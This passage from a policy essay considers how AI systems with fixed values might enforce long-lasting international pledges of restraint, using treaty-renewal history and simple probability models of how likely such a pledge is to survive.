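All of this assumes that governments depend on people, who die and whose successors think differently. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI could make it feasible to remove that source of change, but say little about how likely this is.

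A written constitution leaves later readers to guess what its drafters would have thought about a new case. An AI system could instead spend years learning exactly what the founders meant, and engineers could store copies of it around the world, with error correction to keep them identical. When a hard case came up, officials could consult a fresh copy, which would have had no time to drift. To reduce chance errors, they could give several copies the facts in different orders and take a majority vote. If each copy had one chance in a thousand of misjudging a case, and the copies erred independently, at least two out of three would misjudge only about three cases in a million, but voting would not correct a flaw that all the copies shared.

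AI systems with the same values would then do the work that human officials, soldiers and engineers do now. The founders would not need superhuman systems, and they could accept slow and expensive ones if nobody could compete with them. Because the systems would not age and would have copies elsewhere, a leader's death would no longer bring in somebody with different aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years.

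Several governments could agree on the text of a pledge of restraint and build AI systems whose goal is to uphold it. This could solve the type shift problem altogether, and *AGI and Lock-in* mentions it as a possible way to solve commitment problems.

The argument holds only if engineers learn how to give AI systems the intended values, which they can't yet do, and how to keep those values fixed while the systems learn. Finnveden and his co-authors are less sure of this than of the rest, and they concede that they can't rule out every source of drift. For instance, the concepts used to state a goal could change meaning. An institution determined to prevent this might have to avoid philosophical questions or even halt technological progress. Finnveden and his co-authors also allow that all institutions that think hard enough about ethics might converge on similar behaviour, in which case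 only those that refused to think about it could keep arbitrary values.

The institution would also need uncontested military and economic dominance, and would have to stop anyone else from building a rival of equal power. If one state built it to protect other countries, it would have to police them indefinitely, which is close to what the pledge forbids. The arrangement makes sense only if the protected states help to design it and can check the systems' goals.

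Even then it would be the extreme case of what Jefferson feared. Madison's answer, that people who don't object can be taken to agree, fails if objecting has no effect. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could allow changes only through chosen routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would protect a pledge from neglect and plots, but a later majority could still vote to end it, so its safety would again depend on that majority's values.

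### Choosing what to leave open

A narrow pledge would forbid only overthrowing governments and taking territory. Its meaning is likely to last, because people will probably still recognise an invasion a century from now. The political scientist Dan Altman found in 2020 that attempts to conquer whole countries had become rare since 1945, while seizures of small pieces of land continued, which suggests that a norm holds best where breaches are obvious. But a narrow pledge would have allowed the conditions that the United States imposed on Cuba. A broad pledge would forbid these, along with propaganda and other kinds of influence that states use all the time. Officials who routinely break part of a pledge may stop taking the rest seriously. A state could reduce this danger by putting the narrow and broad commitments in separate documents, so that disputes over propaganda don't weaken the ban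 on conquest.

Review conferences let states update a promise without putting it at risk. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, originally provided for both a review every five years and a decision after 25 years on whether to continue. A failure to renew it would have ended the ban on spreading nuclear weapons. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The approaching deadline had let states without nuclear weapons press the nuclear powers to disarm, and they gave up that leverage in return for promises and a stronger review process. The 2015 and 2022 review conferences ended without an agreed final document, which was embarrassing, but the treaty stayed in force.

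An AI pledge may need frequent reviews. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* envisages a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while people and many institutions keep changing at their old pace. Voters' values would then change no faster than they do now, but the pledge's definitions could be out of date within months. A standing committee could revise the definitions every year, provided no revision permitted something the old wording had forbidden.

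Drafters could also require the consent of the people the pledge protects. Finland can't change the autonomy law of the Åland Islands, a Swedish-speaking province of about 30,000 people, unless the islands' own parliament agrees. In 1868 the United States similarly promised the Sioux that they would lose no more reservation land unless three quarters of their adult men signed. Prospectors found gold in the Black Hills in 1874, and in 1877 Congress took the hills under an agreement that only about a tenth of the men had signed. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux compensation, which they have refused because they want the land.

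Requiring the protected state's consent to change a pledge doesn't stop a dominant state that ignores the rule, but it makes the breach easy to see. It also protects the pledge against slow change, since one side can't redefine the words alone. However, the protected state's government may change too. The rule would be useless if the dominant state could install a friendly government there and ask it to waive the pledge, so the drafters should require the consent of several states and disregard consent from any government that took office with the dominant state's help.

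### What a twenty-year renewal gains and risks

Congress has some experience renewing a promise to a vulnerable group. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required places with a record of racial discrimination to get federal approval before changing their election rules, but only for five years. Congress renewed the requirement four times, most recently in 2006, when it passed 390 to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. The 2006 renewal didn't update the formula that decided which places were covered, and in 2013 the Supreme Court struck the formula down because it relied on data from decades earlier. The renewals kept the promise popular in Congress, but the vote was so easy that members had little reason to fix the formula.

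Suppose a pledge passes through ten successions in 40 years, and people gradually forget why the state made it. The breach risk is 1% at the first succession, 2% at the second and so on, up to 10% at the tenth. The pledge then has about a 57% chance of lasting 40 years. Now suppose the state has to renew it after 20 years, and the debate reminds people of its purpose, so the risk goes back to 1% and starts to climb again. If renewal were certain, the pledge would have a 74% chance of lasting that long.

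| Chance that the renewal passes | Pledge survives 40 years |
|---|---|
| No renewal needed | 57% |
| 100% | 74% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 75% | 55% |

Renewal is worth the risk only if its chance of passing is above about 77% and it actually refreshes people's commitment. If the risk of breach were a constant 2% at every succession, a pledge would have an 82% chance of lasting without renewal, and a renewal vote with a 90% chance of passing would lower that to 74%.

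The vote could also give State B, with its 20% limit, a reason to attack beforehand, if B expected A to be dominant soon after the vote and thought the vote had a 25% chance of failing. An aggressive leader in A would have less reason to break the pledge in its last year, but only because she could wait for it to expire and then do the same thing legally.

Holding the vote ten years early would help with both problems. A would vote in year 10 on whether to extend the pledge from year 20 to year 40, and could try again before year 20 if that vote failed. If each vote had a 75% chance of passing and the votes were independent, one of the two would pass about 94% of the time. If the successful debate still reset the risk at year 20, the pledge's chance of lasting 40 years would rise to 69%. Both votes might fail for the same reason, though, so the true figure is probably lower. Rivals would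 also have years of warning after a first defeat, which they could use to negotiate or arm.

If AI advanced quickly, A could become dominant during those years. The drafters could therefore add that the pledge can't expire while A is dominant unless the protected states agree. Jefferson would have called that an act of force against the living, and a later majority might agree with him. Even with this clause, that majority could still drop the inspections and bring the chips home when the original term ended.
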